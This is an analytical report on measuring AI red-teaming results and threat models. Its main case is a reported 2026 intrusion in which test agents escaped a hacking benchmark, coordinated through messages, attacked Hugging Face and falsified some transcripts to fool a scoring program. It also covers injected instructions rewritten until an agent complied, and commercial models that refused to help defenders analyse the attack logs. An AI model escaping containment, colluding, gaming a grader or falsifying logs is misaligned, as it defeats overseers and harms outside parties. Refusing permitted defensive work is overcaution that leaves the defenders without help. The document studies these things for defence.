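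The trials are often less independent than they look. The 300 might consist of 30 different attacks, each run ten times. If each attack either always works or always fails, the repeats add nothing, and 300 clean trials give the same bound as 30, about 10%. Scoring errors also weaken the bound. If the scoring program misses half of the successful attacks, 300 apparently clean trials support a bound no tighter than 2%.

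Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate estimates a probability, and that this probability is defined only once somebody has specified a threat model. The threat model has to state what counts as success, which goals attackers pursue and how often, and the conditions they work under, such as their resources and knowledge of the system. The paper deals mainly with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse.

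Many comparisons of attack success rates are worthless because the tests were run differently. Suppose a vendor reports that 40% of attacks succeed against a rival's triage agent and 10% against its own. If testers had five tries per attack against the rival's agent and one against the vendor's, the two figures measure different things, and more trials wouldn't make them comparable. The hospital would make the same mistake if it tested its agent with different sets of attacks before and after a fix, then credited the fix with the whole improvement.

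### When the attacker adapts

The 1% bound also holds only if the criminal chooses his attacks the way the testers did. A real attacker learns from each failure and looks for a case that the tests missed.

Suppose a malicious email can be worded in 1,000 ways, of which one always works on the triage agent and the rest never do. If the testers pick wordings at random, the true success rate is 0.1%, and 300 trials will produce no successful attack about 74% of the time. The hospital's bound of 1% would be correct but useless against a criminal who finds the one wording that works, because he can use it every time.

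Something close to this happened in the February exercise. Several researchers tried to impersonate an agent's owner and failed before one succeeded by opening a new private channel. Shapira and colleagues reused the method in a later experiment, and it worked again. In another case, a researcher hid instructions in an outside document that an agent consulted. The agent refused about half the time. After each refusal, the researcher rewrote the instructions, sometimes drawing on the reasons the agent had given, until the agent complied in every case. A test with fixed wording would have shown a success rate of around 50%, but an attacker willing to rewrite the instructions could reach 100%.

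The hospital can allow for this by counting a whole campaign as one trial. It gives the testers the criminal's $10,000 and a weekend, and lets them change their approach as they learn. But campaigns are expensive, and even if ten of them all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is still 26%. The hospital therefore gets weaker evidence from testing a realistic attacker than from testing an unrealistic one many times.

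AI testers make this choice easier. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on the Zero Energy range cost $168, so 59 campaigns at that price would cost about $10,000 and lower the bound to 5%. Testing a real hospital network would probably cost more than testing a small simulated one. The 59 runs would also be weaker evidence than attempts by 59 different criminals, because runs of the same model might all overlook the same route.

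Some requirements don't need sampling. An engineer can read the network's settings to check whether the hospital has removed the routes between its office computers. The testers can then spend their time looking for connections that the settings don't show, such as an old printer attached to two networks.

### Stages that few people test

A red team can also report a clean result for a stage of the attack that it never really tried. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, a survey that now covers 274 papers, counted how many of them describe agents for each stage of an attack:

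| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 35 |
| Scanning | 22 |
| Finding vulnerabilities | 52 |
| Exploiting them | 50 |
| Actions after the break-in, such as spreading | 13 |
| Keeping a foothold (persistence) | 2 |
| Getting data out (exfiltration) | 3 |

A paper can count towards several stages. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that researchers prefer stages where they can see immediately whether an attack worked. Researchers may also have ethical doubts about building malware that hides and survives on its own. The models they used also had trouble staying undetected for long.

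The survey covers published research, so it may understate what commercial red teams do. But a hospital that builds its tests from published tools will probably get agents that are good at breaking in and do little afterwards. This is a serious gap because the hospital's divided network and backup records only matter after a break-in.

The hospital can fill the gap by starting some tests partway through an attack. It could give the testers access to an ordinary office computer and ask them to keep that access for two weeks, through restarts and password changes. It could also plant a harmless marked file and see whether they can get it out of the building without setting off an alarm.

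Teams that test AI and teams that test ordinary networks also tend to overlook what the other tests. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on traditional red-teaming. None of the traditional papers mentioned an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning the target system or exploiting its ordinary software. The triage agent needs both kinds of testing, because an email that misleads it can do far more harm if a forgotten permission lets the agent switch off computers than if it can only sort alerts.

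Sinha and her co-authors argue against keeping the two fields apart, because attackers take the easiest route, whether it leads through the model or the software around it. Some researchers prefer to separate the fields because they think AI differs in kind from other software and that network security procedures would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing subject. For agents, Sinha's argument is convincing, since Pasquini and his co-authors did most of their damage by exploiting weaknesses in the surrounding software after getting in through the model.

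### Testers that share the defence's blind spots

The hospital might use the same AI model to write and test its containment software. The model may tend to overlook the same mistakes when testing code that it tends to make when writing it. The software and its tests can then fail together, just as alarms that read the same log can.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a way to measure whether the tester and the model that wrote the software fail independently. The hospital divides the rate at which the tester misses the model's flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws from other sources. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two fail independently. If the tester misses 30% of the model's flaws but only 10% of those that the hospital's staff planted by hand, the ratio is 3. If the model left 40 flaws in the software, the tester would miss 12 of them, although the results on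 the planted flaws would suggest that it missed only four.

Using a testing model from a different company may not be enough, because both companies' models were probably trained on much of the same public code. Ghanem recommends adding other kinds of methods, such as programs that check code against fixed rules, or mathematical proofs. These don't share a model's tendencies, but each covers only certain kinds of flaw. A human reviewer can also help, preferably one who forms an opinion before seeing the model's result.

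Ghanem hypothesises that the builder, the defender and the tester all fail together when they share a model. Nobody has measured this directly, and the evidence so far concerns pairs rather than all three. Ghanem cites a study in which models' mistakes overlapped more as the models became more capable. The two agents that checked with their owner's Discord account are a small example of the same problem. One of them praised their agreement as "good redundancy", although both had relied on the same account.

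Automated testing is still worth having. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted flaws. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real open-source software, at an average cost of about $152 per task. A hospital relying on such systems would want to know whether the nine flaws they missed had anything in common.

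### Does red-teaming need a threat model?

One view is that red-teaming is simply threat modelling in practice. People who attack a real system find routes and harms that nobody would have listed by reasoning alone, and a single successful attack proves that a weakness exists. Shapira and her co-authors defend their exercise in roughly these terms.

Critics argue that red-teaming proves little without a stated threat model. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) says the usual aim is to cover the whole "harm surface" of an AI system, but notes that the field has no coherent theory behind it. Without a description of that surface, nobody can tell how much of it a test covered. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that experts disagree on the scope of a red-team exercise and on how to judge one, which raises the worry that some exercises are mainly for show.

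The critics are right about clean results. If the hospital hears only that a red team attacked its triage agent and failed, it doesn't know whether the team spent an hour or a month, or whether it tried the logs. The criticism is weaker when an attack succeeds. The private-channel trick exposed a real flaw, and the agent's owner could fix it without having described any attacker in advance.

The owner would need a threat model to decide how urgently to fix the flaw. An owner who follows OpenClaw's advice and keeps strangers out of the agent's channels can treat it as minor, but it is an emergency for a company whose agent answers the public.

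Even a stated threat model can mislead if the organisation under test gets to choose it. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) reports Feffer and colleagues' argument that red-teaming can become "security theater" because it is so adjustable, starting with the choice of threat model. A vendor whose product fails against a criminal with $10,000 could publish only its results against one with $1,000. The hospital can guard against this by writing the attacker's budget and starting access, and the definition of a successful attack, into the contract before testing begins. It should also pay for a few extra days in which the testers may ignore those terms and try whatever they like.

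## What did the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 show about earlier threat models?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without its permission. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) describes this as the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack. Defenders had already written threat models for such attacks, so the intrusion is a rare chance to check those threat models against a real case.

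### What happened

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw. OpenAI ran it with GPT-5.6 Sol and with a research model that it had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. It had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their maximum capability. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any model, and some may have been impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave each other messages on a shared internal service, and on 8 July some of them escaped from the test environment and reached the public internet.

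On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. The next day, agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made one of Hugging Face's computers return its own passwords when it processed the file. Later that day they got the company's computers to run their commands. They then gained administrator access to clusters (groups of servers that work together), read private data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's security team cut off their network access on 13 July.

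Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company knew that an AI agent system had run the whole intrusion, but not which model it used or who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer checking on its own data. It connected its agents to the intrusion only on 20 July, when staff investigating an alert on OpenAI's network found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the attack during a test.

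OpenAI then let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate on its premises for six days. Hugging Face and OpenAI had both concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

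To pass a task, an agent had to retrieve a secret string from the target software. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had worked out how to calculate the strings for every task. But they believed that the scoring program would also read their transcripts and reject any string they hadn't obtained by exploiting the intended flaw. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, but the agents broke into another company to look for clues about it.

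METR covered the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July, not OpenAI's handling of the incident. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the findings, although METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. The investigators had so many long transcripts that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

### How many agents, and how many actions?

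The published figures differ mostly because they count different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Tens of thousands | Agents that OpenAI launched for the tests |
| About 1,200 | Agents that used the main message board |
| About 700 | Agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face |
| More than 70,000 | Messages and files that agents posted on the board |
| About 17,600 | Actions that Hugging Face recovered from logs |
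| 41 | Hugging Face computers on which agents ran commands |

The figure of 17,600 actions comes from Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July. It includes actions that were not aimed at Hugging Face. According to the daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 3,779 of the 17,600 took place on 9 July, when the agents were still escaping and setting up a base on another company's servers. The figure also leaves out any actions that Hugging Face could not recover. Dividing 17,600 by 700 to get 25 actions per agent would therefore be meaningless.

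### An undirected attack

The intrusion was an undirected attack, not misuse. OpenAI asked the agents to hack the software in the test, but no person asked them to attack Hugging Face. It wasn't a hijacking either, because no outsider took control of the agents. However, even though many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, they joined in after reading other agents' messages, much as an agent might follow instructions planted in an email.

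A threat model that starts from a list of attackers and their motives would have missed this intrusion, because no analyst would have listed wanting to find out how a test is marked as a motive. Kohnfelder and Garg's broader definition of a threat, which doesn't require an attacker, does include it. On the day it disclosed the intrusion, Hugging Face still didn't know whether it was dealing with a criminal, but it didn't need to know this to close the flaws, replace the stolen credentials and rebuild its servers.

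The intrusion's origin matters more for deciding who should be held responsible for the damage. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asked why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under US computer crime law, and how the case differed from the Morris Worm, another experiment that escaped control.

### What defenders had foreseen

Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting. The agents gained access, ran code, stole credentials, raised their privileges and spread, all of which are familiar ATT&CK tactics. Many of the weaknesses were ordinary too. noze points to three configuration mistakes: a signing key that a compromised program could read, a key to the company's private network left on a server, and a shared account with far too many privileges, which alone gave access to several clusters.

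*The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) goes further and calls the incident an operational security failure rather than an AI capability result. That is fair to OpenAI's critics but understates what the agents did. They found and exploited previously unknown flaws at both companies, so fixing the three mistakes would have limited their spread inside Hugging Face but would not have kept them out.

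The agents also organised themselves. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of the work. They developed signals for claiming a job or telling others to stop, and some risked failing their own task to collect information for the group. The HACCA projection had listed coordination between copies of an agent as one of five core tactics. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart, and its threat model did not consider that they might find each other. They had less need for the HACCA's other abilities because OpenAI was supplying the computing power, and their activity fell sharply once many of their test runs ended.

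The attack ran at machine speed mainly in the sense that hundreds of agents tried many routes at once. The agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face computer at 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July. They had full control of a server by 19:53, and at 22:43 they stole the credential that gave access to several clusters. By comparison, the criminals in CrowdStrike's data took 29 minutes on average to spread, though the two measurements cover slightly different intervals. A person who answered an alarm that Saturday afternoon would have had hours to act.

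### Alerts that brought no prompt response

No one at Hugging Face acted in those hours. According to noze, several of the company's security tools had picked up signs of the intrusion, but nothing raised the priority of those signs, so nobody saw the full extent of the attack while it was under way. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of the Cloud Security Alliance post-mortem, writes for SANS that each early probe was too minor to trigger escalation. Hugging Face's AI triage eventually connected the signals, but apparently not until Monday. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

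OpenAI had more warning. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On Saturday 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and to the message board, and decided the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, they discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the service that hosted the board. They rebuilt the service and the tests resumed on 7 July, but the agents were on the internet the next day.

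The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the board. Jake Williams, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), called OpenAI's failure to prepare for further exploits "nothing short of negligence". The June decision is understandable, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to scan things.

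At OpenAI, people received a real alert, investigated it correctly and left the agents running. Better detection would not have changed that decision. The account of the hospital's race against the attacker relied on the assumption that a real alert leads to containment.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the June alert reached staff two weeks before the breach. The more important change is that OpenAI now expects the teams that receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the agents kept running unless somebody found a reason to stop them.

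### When the defender's model refuses to help

Hugging Face needed AI to analyse the logs because there were too many events for people to read. It first sent them to leading commercial models, which refused because the logs contained real attack commands and the models' guardrails could not distinguish investigators from attackers. noze names Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable among these models.

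The responders switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable (open-weight) model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving their systems. The analysis took hours instead of days.

The agents had disguised much of their traffic, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the responders eventually recovered. A company that relied on that search would have changed the stolen passwords it found and left the other three quarters working.

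Hugging Face says it did not anticipate that guardrails would block legitimate security work, though AI developers had known of the problem for some time. OpenAI already had its trusted access scheme, but Hugging Face joined it only after the attack. Sophos' *When the attacker is an AI agent* notes the irony that forecasts had predicted attackers would use open-weight models and defenders would use closed ones.

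The evidence was also unusual. Lee describes logs full of the agents' monologues and test code that looked like malware. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because its staff couldn't tell the test code from real malware.

Some records may also have been false. To deceive the scoring program, the agents had researched how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran. METR found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and METR did not check OpenAI's report. Either way, defenders should keep a copy of the logs where agents can't alter them.

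### Detecting what the agent achieves

Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, compared the public accounts of the attack with its existing detection rules and found rules for several stages. One raises an alarm when a data-processing program opens a command shell, and others do so when a program collects passwords or reads many of a cluster's secrets in quick succession.

Elastic recommends concentrating on outcomes. It lists four that recur in such intrusions:

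- a data-processing program or web service starts a shell, a downloader or a decoder
- something collects credentials
- somebody uses those credentials in an unusual way
- a new or AI-related program contacts an unusual destination

An agent can't easily avoid these outcomes by changing its tools, so Elastic advises keeping alerts on even when an approved AI agent triggers them. Odd behaviour, such as repeating an action that has already succeeded, can help an investigator recognise an agent, but Elastic would not block anything on that basis alone.

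The timing of the attack shows a weakness in the first outcome on the list. The agents obtained Hugging Face's passwords at 04:38 on 11 July, more than 11 hours before they first ran a command. An alarm for unexpected shells would not have gone off during that time, so an alarm for unusual credential use had a better chance of catching them early.

Elastic says it does not claim to cover every variant the agents tried, or agents built specifically to evade its rules. It replayed the attack through its AI triage product using mock data based on the public accounts. The replay shows that the product can piece together a known attack, but not whether it would have found this one among Hugging Face's ordinary traffic or how many false alarms it would have raised. Elastic also has an interest in concluding that its customers should switch on more of its features. Hugging Face already had tools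 that produced signals, so more rules might only give a similar company more signals to review.

### Four requirements

The hospital can turn these failures into requirements of its own. The figures are illustrative.

| What went wrong | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Staff investigated an alert and let the agents continue | At any hour, if staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they isolate the systems involved | Stage an ambiguous intrusion at 3 a.m. on a Sunday without warning the people on call, and time it from the first alert to isolation |
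| Each warning sign looked minor | Three minor signs linked to one account or computer within an hour raise a severe alert | During ordinary traffic, run an attack in which every step stays below the alarm threshold |
| Agents used stolen credentials | A severe alert goes out within one minute when anyone, including an approved agent, uses a program's credential on the wrong computer | Use ten such credentials from the wrong computers, some of them through the hospital's own agents |
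| Commercial models refused to analyse the evidence | A model on machines the hospital controls finds 95% of the stolen credentials in an attack log within four hours | Every three months, disconnect the model from the internet and give it a disguised log with 100 planted credentials |

The 30-minute rule will cause some wrongful shutdowns. If all ten of the hospital's daily false alarms count as severe, and staff fail to clear one in 20 of them in time, the rule would add 3.5 wrongful shutdowns a week to the seven or so that the hospital's automatic software already causes. That would put the hospital just over its limit of ten, so it would have to clear alarms faster or have fewer of them. For equipment connected to a patient, isolation might mean cutting off the network while leaving the machine running.

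Few hospitals have computing resources or AI specialists like Hugging Face's. A hospital could pay an incident response company to keep a model ready, but it should still run the test, because a contract doesn't show that the model will answer. Like the triage agent, the model needs tight limits on what it can do.

### Should guardrails be looser?

The lockout seems a good argument for relaxing guardrails. Willison (2026) considers the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes it harder to secure software. A criminal can download GLM-5.2 as easily as Hugging Face did, so the refusals delayed the defenders without stopping criminals from getting a capable model.

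But a criminal could send a commercial model the same logs and claim to be a victim. An explanation of why an attack command failed would help him fix the command. If developers accepted such requests from everyone, attackers could use the developers' best models for work they now have to do with weaker ones.

The safeguards in OpenAI's products might also have prevented this attack. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that running the agents with its products' instructions and software could cut their tendency to attack systems outside the test by more than a factor of 100, and that its filters would have flagged the high-risk output. These are the company's own preliminary results, but they weaken the argument that guardrails only hinder defenders. Hugging Face had good reason to complain about guardrails, but wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures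 on hosted models.

A better remedy is to vet defenders before an emergency, through trusted access, and keep a local model as a backup. Vetted access lets the hospital use a stronger model. The backup still works if that model refuses, or if privacy law bars the hospital from sending patient data to an outside company.

### How much can one case support?

The intrusion shows that agents can break into the production systems of a technically skilled company and spread through them with no human direction. It does not show how often this will happen, and several of its features were unusual.

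The agents made little effort to hide from Hugging Face. They repeated actions that had already worked and left behind encryption keys that helped the responders read their traffic. The disguised traffic is a partial exception, but most of their attempts at deception targeted the scoring program. An agent told by a criminal to stay quiet would probably leave fewer signs, so an alarm that would have caught these agents might miss it.

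Their odd goal also limited the damage. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the tests. A ransomware group with the same access could have encrypted the company's systems, and a spy could have tried to tamper with models that other organisations download. The limited damage is therefore no reason to expect the next such intrusion to be mild.

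In other ways the intrusion went beyond what an ordinary criminal could do today, because OpenAI supplied the computing power for tens of thousands of agents and an unreleased model with reduced safeguards. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits just to investigate it.

Other models have also shown the behaviour behind the attack. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models in hacking evaluations and found that all five tried to cheat, in 8% to 14% of runs. In about half of its cheating runs, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a system other than the intended target. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had seen agents escape from test environments to cheat, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Probably few of these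 attempts went nearly as far as the Hugging Face intrusion. By late July, OpenAI had found nothing else of comparable severity in its own records.

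## How far can misuse be anticipated before it happens?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face used steps that defenders had listed for years, but nobody had listed the agents' reason for breaking in. Such omissions are normal in threat modelling. In experiments, people miss many threats even when those threats are in a textbook.

### How many threats do analysts miss?

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students apply STRIDE to a newspaper publisher's online system. The students worked in teams of about four, using a 50-page description of the system and a book of threat trees, which are branching checklists of the ways an attack can happen. The researchers worked out which entries in the trees applied to the system, then marked each team's list of threats against them.

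In the first two years, ten teams found an average of 21 real threats, missed 39, and reported about five that were wrong. In the third year, four more teams analysed a version with some security controls already in place and overlooked 69% of the applicable threats, compared with 64% in the first two years.

The best student team found 53 threats and missed two, while the worst found eight and missed 52. Spending longer did not reliably help. Teams that rated the search as harder tended to find more, and the students seemed unaware of how much they had missed. They were novices, but they had more training than most practitioners at Microsoft, who reportedly got two hours at most. A hospital therefore can't use its analysts' confidence to judge whether its threat model is complete.

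Combining several teams' lists might catch many more threats. In the two categories with the most omissions, the researchers found no particular threat that teams kept forgetting. If three teams each miss 64% of threats independently, their combined list misses about 26% (0.64^3).

The scoring could not measure failures to anticipate new threats, which are the omissions that matter most for agents. A threat counted as correct only if it matched an entry in the trees, so the researchers would have marked a real but entirely new threat as an error.

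An incomplete analysis can still be worth doing. Before using STRIDE, the four third-year teams ignored how users would prove their identity, although the assignment explicitly asked about it. After using it, they required hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that expire, and monitoring for password guessing. Four teams are too few to prove much, but the change is large.

The choice of method also affects how many threats people find. In *Experimental comparison of attack trees and misuse cases for security threat identification* (Opdahl and Sindre, 2009), students found more threats with attack trees than with misuse cases. Attack trees are diagrams that start from an attacker's goal and branch into ways of achieving it. The result is more convincing because Opdahl and Sindre had developed misuse cases themselves.

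*Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* repeated the comparison with practitioners at their workplaces, and attack trees again performed better. Misuse cases drew more attention to threats from earlier stages of development, so a team might want to use both. The advantage of attack trees may be small, since *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) notes that the difference was not statistically significant in one of the comparisons.

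Analysts also leave threats out on purpose. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) examined 640 assumptions in 96 threat models of the same system and found that analysts used them mainly to exclude threats from further study. Some exclusion is unavoidable, but if an excluded threat later occurs, nobody can tell whether it was excluded or forgotten unless someone recorded the decision.

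### Can AI fill the gaps?

A language model can produce a long list of threats in minutes, but somebody has to check it. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tested models on sorting threats into the six STRIDE categories. Some answers contained no valid category, invented a new one or cited references that don't exist. Others gave a category and then contradicted it in the explanation. The study concludes that nobody should trust the tested models to do threat modelling alone, even those with reasonable average scores. It appeared in May, so it did not cover the strongest models of late 2026, which may be more reliable.

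Better threat models would also need better tests. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) points out that researchers usually compare a tool's results with those of people. If the people missed a threat, the comparison won't reveal that the tool missed it too. An application with known flaws gives the tester a more reliable standard, but only for flaws that somebody already knew about.

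*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) compares threats from STRIDE-GPT, an AI threat-modelling tool, with a catalogue of threats to a protocol that lets agents make payments. It checks which catalogued threats the tool finds and whether the tool finds any that the catalogue lacks, so the design can give credit for new ideas. But a language model does the matching, and it could share the tool's blind spots.

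### From a possible misuse to a likely one

Even with a complete list, the hospital would not know which threats to expect. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) judge the likelihood of malicious use in three stages. Plausibility is whether an AI system can do the harmful thing at all, performance is how well it does it, and observed use is whether people actually use it that way.

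In the hospital ransomware scenario, testers could give a new model a copy of the hospital's network and see whether it can encrypt the records even once. They could then run many attempts and compare its success rate and cost with those of a criminal using rented ransomware. Later, investigators could look for criminals using the model in real attacks.

| Stage | What the evidence can establish | What it leaves open | When it arrives |
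|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | The model can do it, or comes close | Whether a criminal would find it useful | Before release, if the developer tests for it |
| Performance | How reliable, cheap and easy it is compared with other tools | Whether the results hold outside the laboratory | Later, because good experiments take time |
| Observed use | Who uses the model, for what and how often, among the cases found | How many cases nobody found, and what the next model will change | After somebody has tried it |

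A failed plausibility test is weak evidence, because the testers may not have brought out what the model can do. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. They mention a study that improved a model's results by adding "Take a deep breath" to the request.

A successful test can also mislead if it lacks a baseline for comparison. In 2023, students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four possible pandemic pathogens, and the result drew policymakers' attention. The study did not check whether the students could have done as well with a search engine. Later studies that made such comparisons gave a less clear picture of the danger.

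Performance tests can fill that gap, but they also have limits. Researchers can't ethically give a new model to a real propaganda agency to see how the agency uses it. Criminals may also have a version of the model without guardrails, so Goldstein and Sastry recommend testing several versions.

Observed use is the most direct evidence of misuse, but it takes the longest to arrive. Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 espionage campaign only after the attackers had begun using its model against real companies. A low count of detected cases can also mean either that misuse is rare or that detection is poor.

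How long to wait before acting should depend on the harm. If a misuse would be mild and easy to reverse, a developer can reasonably wait for performance results before restricting a useful model. If an attack could stop a city's water, good evidence that it is plausible should be enough to start preparing.

Goldstein and Sastry mainly had human users in mind, and their method can reduce uncertainty only about misuses that somebody has thought to examine. It would not have helped much in the Hugging Face case, where no person chose the target.

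### How forecasts have turned out

Past security forecasts have sometimes picked the wrong danger. In the 1980s, US government analysts worried that public encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide their activities. Goldstein and Sastry also cite a review of 400 long-term forecasts from 16 papers, most of which were right less than half the time. Forecasts can also be too cautious. By 2023, AI was doing much better on a benchmark of mathematics problems than some experts had predicted.

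ChaosGPT is an example of alarm that came too early. In spring 2023, somebody gave the goal of destroying humanity to Auto-GPT, free software that let a language model plan and carry out its own next steps. Some people online wanted ChaosGPT's creator prosecuted, and one called for global monitoring and an end to encryption. The agent moved aimlessly from task to task and achieved almost nothing.

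Some observers were also wrong to take that failure as evidence that the approach wouldn't work. Three years later, agents built on the same basic idea could get through AISI's hardened Zero Energy network. One person in the 2023 discussion had imagined an agent hacking into a computing cluster while pursuing some other goal, which is a fair description of what happened in July 2026.

The HACCA forecast of 2028–2030 extends two trends, one for software tasks and one for hacking tasks. METR measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete half the time, where length is how long a human professional would need. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, reached 6 hours and 34 minutes on software tasks. The forecast's rough target is one working month, about 192 hours. Reaching it from GPT-5.2's level takes 4.9 doublings, which at seven months each gives late 2028. The hacking trend starts at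 1 hour and 20 minutes in mid-2025 and, doubling every eight months, reaches the target in spring 2030.

Small changes in the assumptions shift these dates considerably. With a faster METR estimate of 4.2 months per doubling, software tasks reach the target in late summer 2027. If the agent has to succeed 80% of the time, GPT-5.2 starts from only 55 minutes and, at the original pace, the target is reached in mid-2030. For this reason, the researchers presented the range as a rough sketch.

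By early December 2026, events had met some parts of the HACCA definition:

| Part of the definition | Met? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks from start to finish without human direction | Yes | Zero Energy and the Hugging Face intrusion |
| Success against well-defended networks | Partly | Strong controls in Zero Energy and a skilled company in July, but nobody responded promptly to alarms |
| Operations lasting weeks or months | No | Less than a week in July, and hours in Zero Energy |
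| Work equal to about ten experienced hackers over several months | Not shown | Hundreds of agents took part in July, but nobody has made the comparison |
| Hidden, lasting access | No | The July agents made little effort to hide from their victim |
| Maintaining their own infrastructure | Partly | They set up a base on another company's servers, but OpenAI ran the models |
| Coordination | Yes | They divided up work and shared what they learned |
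| Acquiring computing power and money | Partly | A different malicious agent looked for models to hijack and recruited others to mine cryptocurrency |
| Surviving attempts to shut them down | No | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access, and their activity fell when OpenAI's test runs ended |
| Adapting and improving | Partly | Agents built and repaired tools during attacks, but did not improve their own models |

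No publicly known system had combined all of these abilities. The forecast could still be right, but defenders shouldn't wait for a complete HACCA before preparing for the abilities that already exist.

The same researchers also wrote a fictional scenario, set in a US intelligence project in 2029, in which an agent escapes from a test environment on a Friday afternoon and nobody notices for many hours. Four months after they published it, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test. The scenario's route was accurate, but its date was badly wrong, which is a reason to prepare for a plausible event without relying on its forecast date.

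### Why anticipation fails

After an attack, an organisation can learn a lot by checking its earlier threat model. If the analysts listed the attack but considered it too difficult, they misjudged a capability, as OpenAI did with the research model it tested in July. More thorough testing might have helped.

Perhaps the hospital expected the attack and had a control against it, but the criminal got around it. He may have learned to recognise the hospital's decoys or kept his agent's activity below the alarm threshold. More testing also helps in this case, but only until he changes his method again. Adaptation also makes forecasts hard to score. If a warning leads every hospital to close a weakness, criminals may never exploit it, and the warning will look like a false alarm.

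A threat model can omit harms because nobody thought of them. Goldstein and Sastry imagine an AI system with access to a radio that causes accidents by speaking convincingly to pilots on air traffic channels. If nobody thinks of this, no red team will test whether pilots would be fooled. Asking experts from other fields, studying misuse of older technology and reading public reports can all identify more harms, but none of these methods can show that the list is complete.

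In other cases, better forecasting would not help, because somebody gave a correct warning and the people in charge did too little. OpenAI's staff traced an alert to the company's agents two weeks before the July breach and let the tests continue. A hospital that learns of an exploited flaw and leaves it unpatched for two months has the same problem.

One incident can have several of these causes, as the July intrusion did. Investigators who stop at the first cause they find may fix only part of the problem.

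### Do published threat models and tools help attackers?

A description of an attack can help a criminal as well as a defender. The danger is greater when researchers publish software that carries out the attack. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduced AI agents for testing the security of networks by attacking them.

Nine papers (17%) reported bypassing a model's guardrails, and none mentioned telling the model's developer about the bypass. Twenty-one (39%) released their code, and another six included attack prompts. More than half noted that others could misuse the work, but only 15% reported a concrete measure to reduce that risk. By contrast, 91% described measures to keep the agent from causing damage during the experiment.

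The audit covers only what researchers reported, so some may have warned developers privately. It also does not show that criminals used any of the released agents, but criminals do use other open-source testing tools, including ARTEX, so the concern is realistic. An agent released in 2024 can become more dangerous without any change to its code if a user connects it to a newer model. Only two of the 54 papers mentioned that better models would increase the potential for abuse.

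The case for publication is also strong. In 72% of the papers, the researchers said their work would address a shortage of security testers or make testing more widely available. A small hospital that can't afford a red team may be able to run a free agent. Open code also lets other researchers find its flaws, as Pasquini and colleagues did with 12 testing tools.

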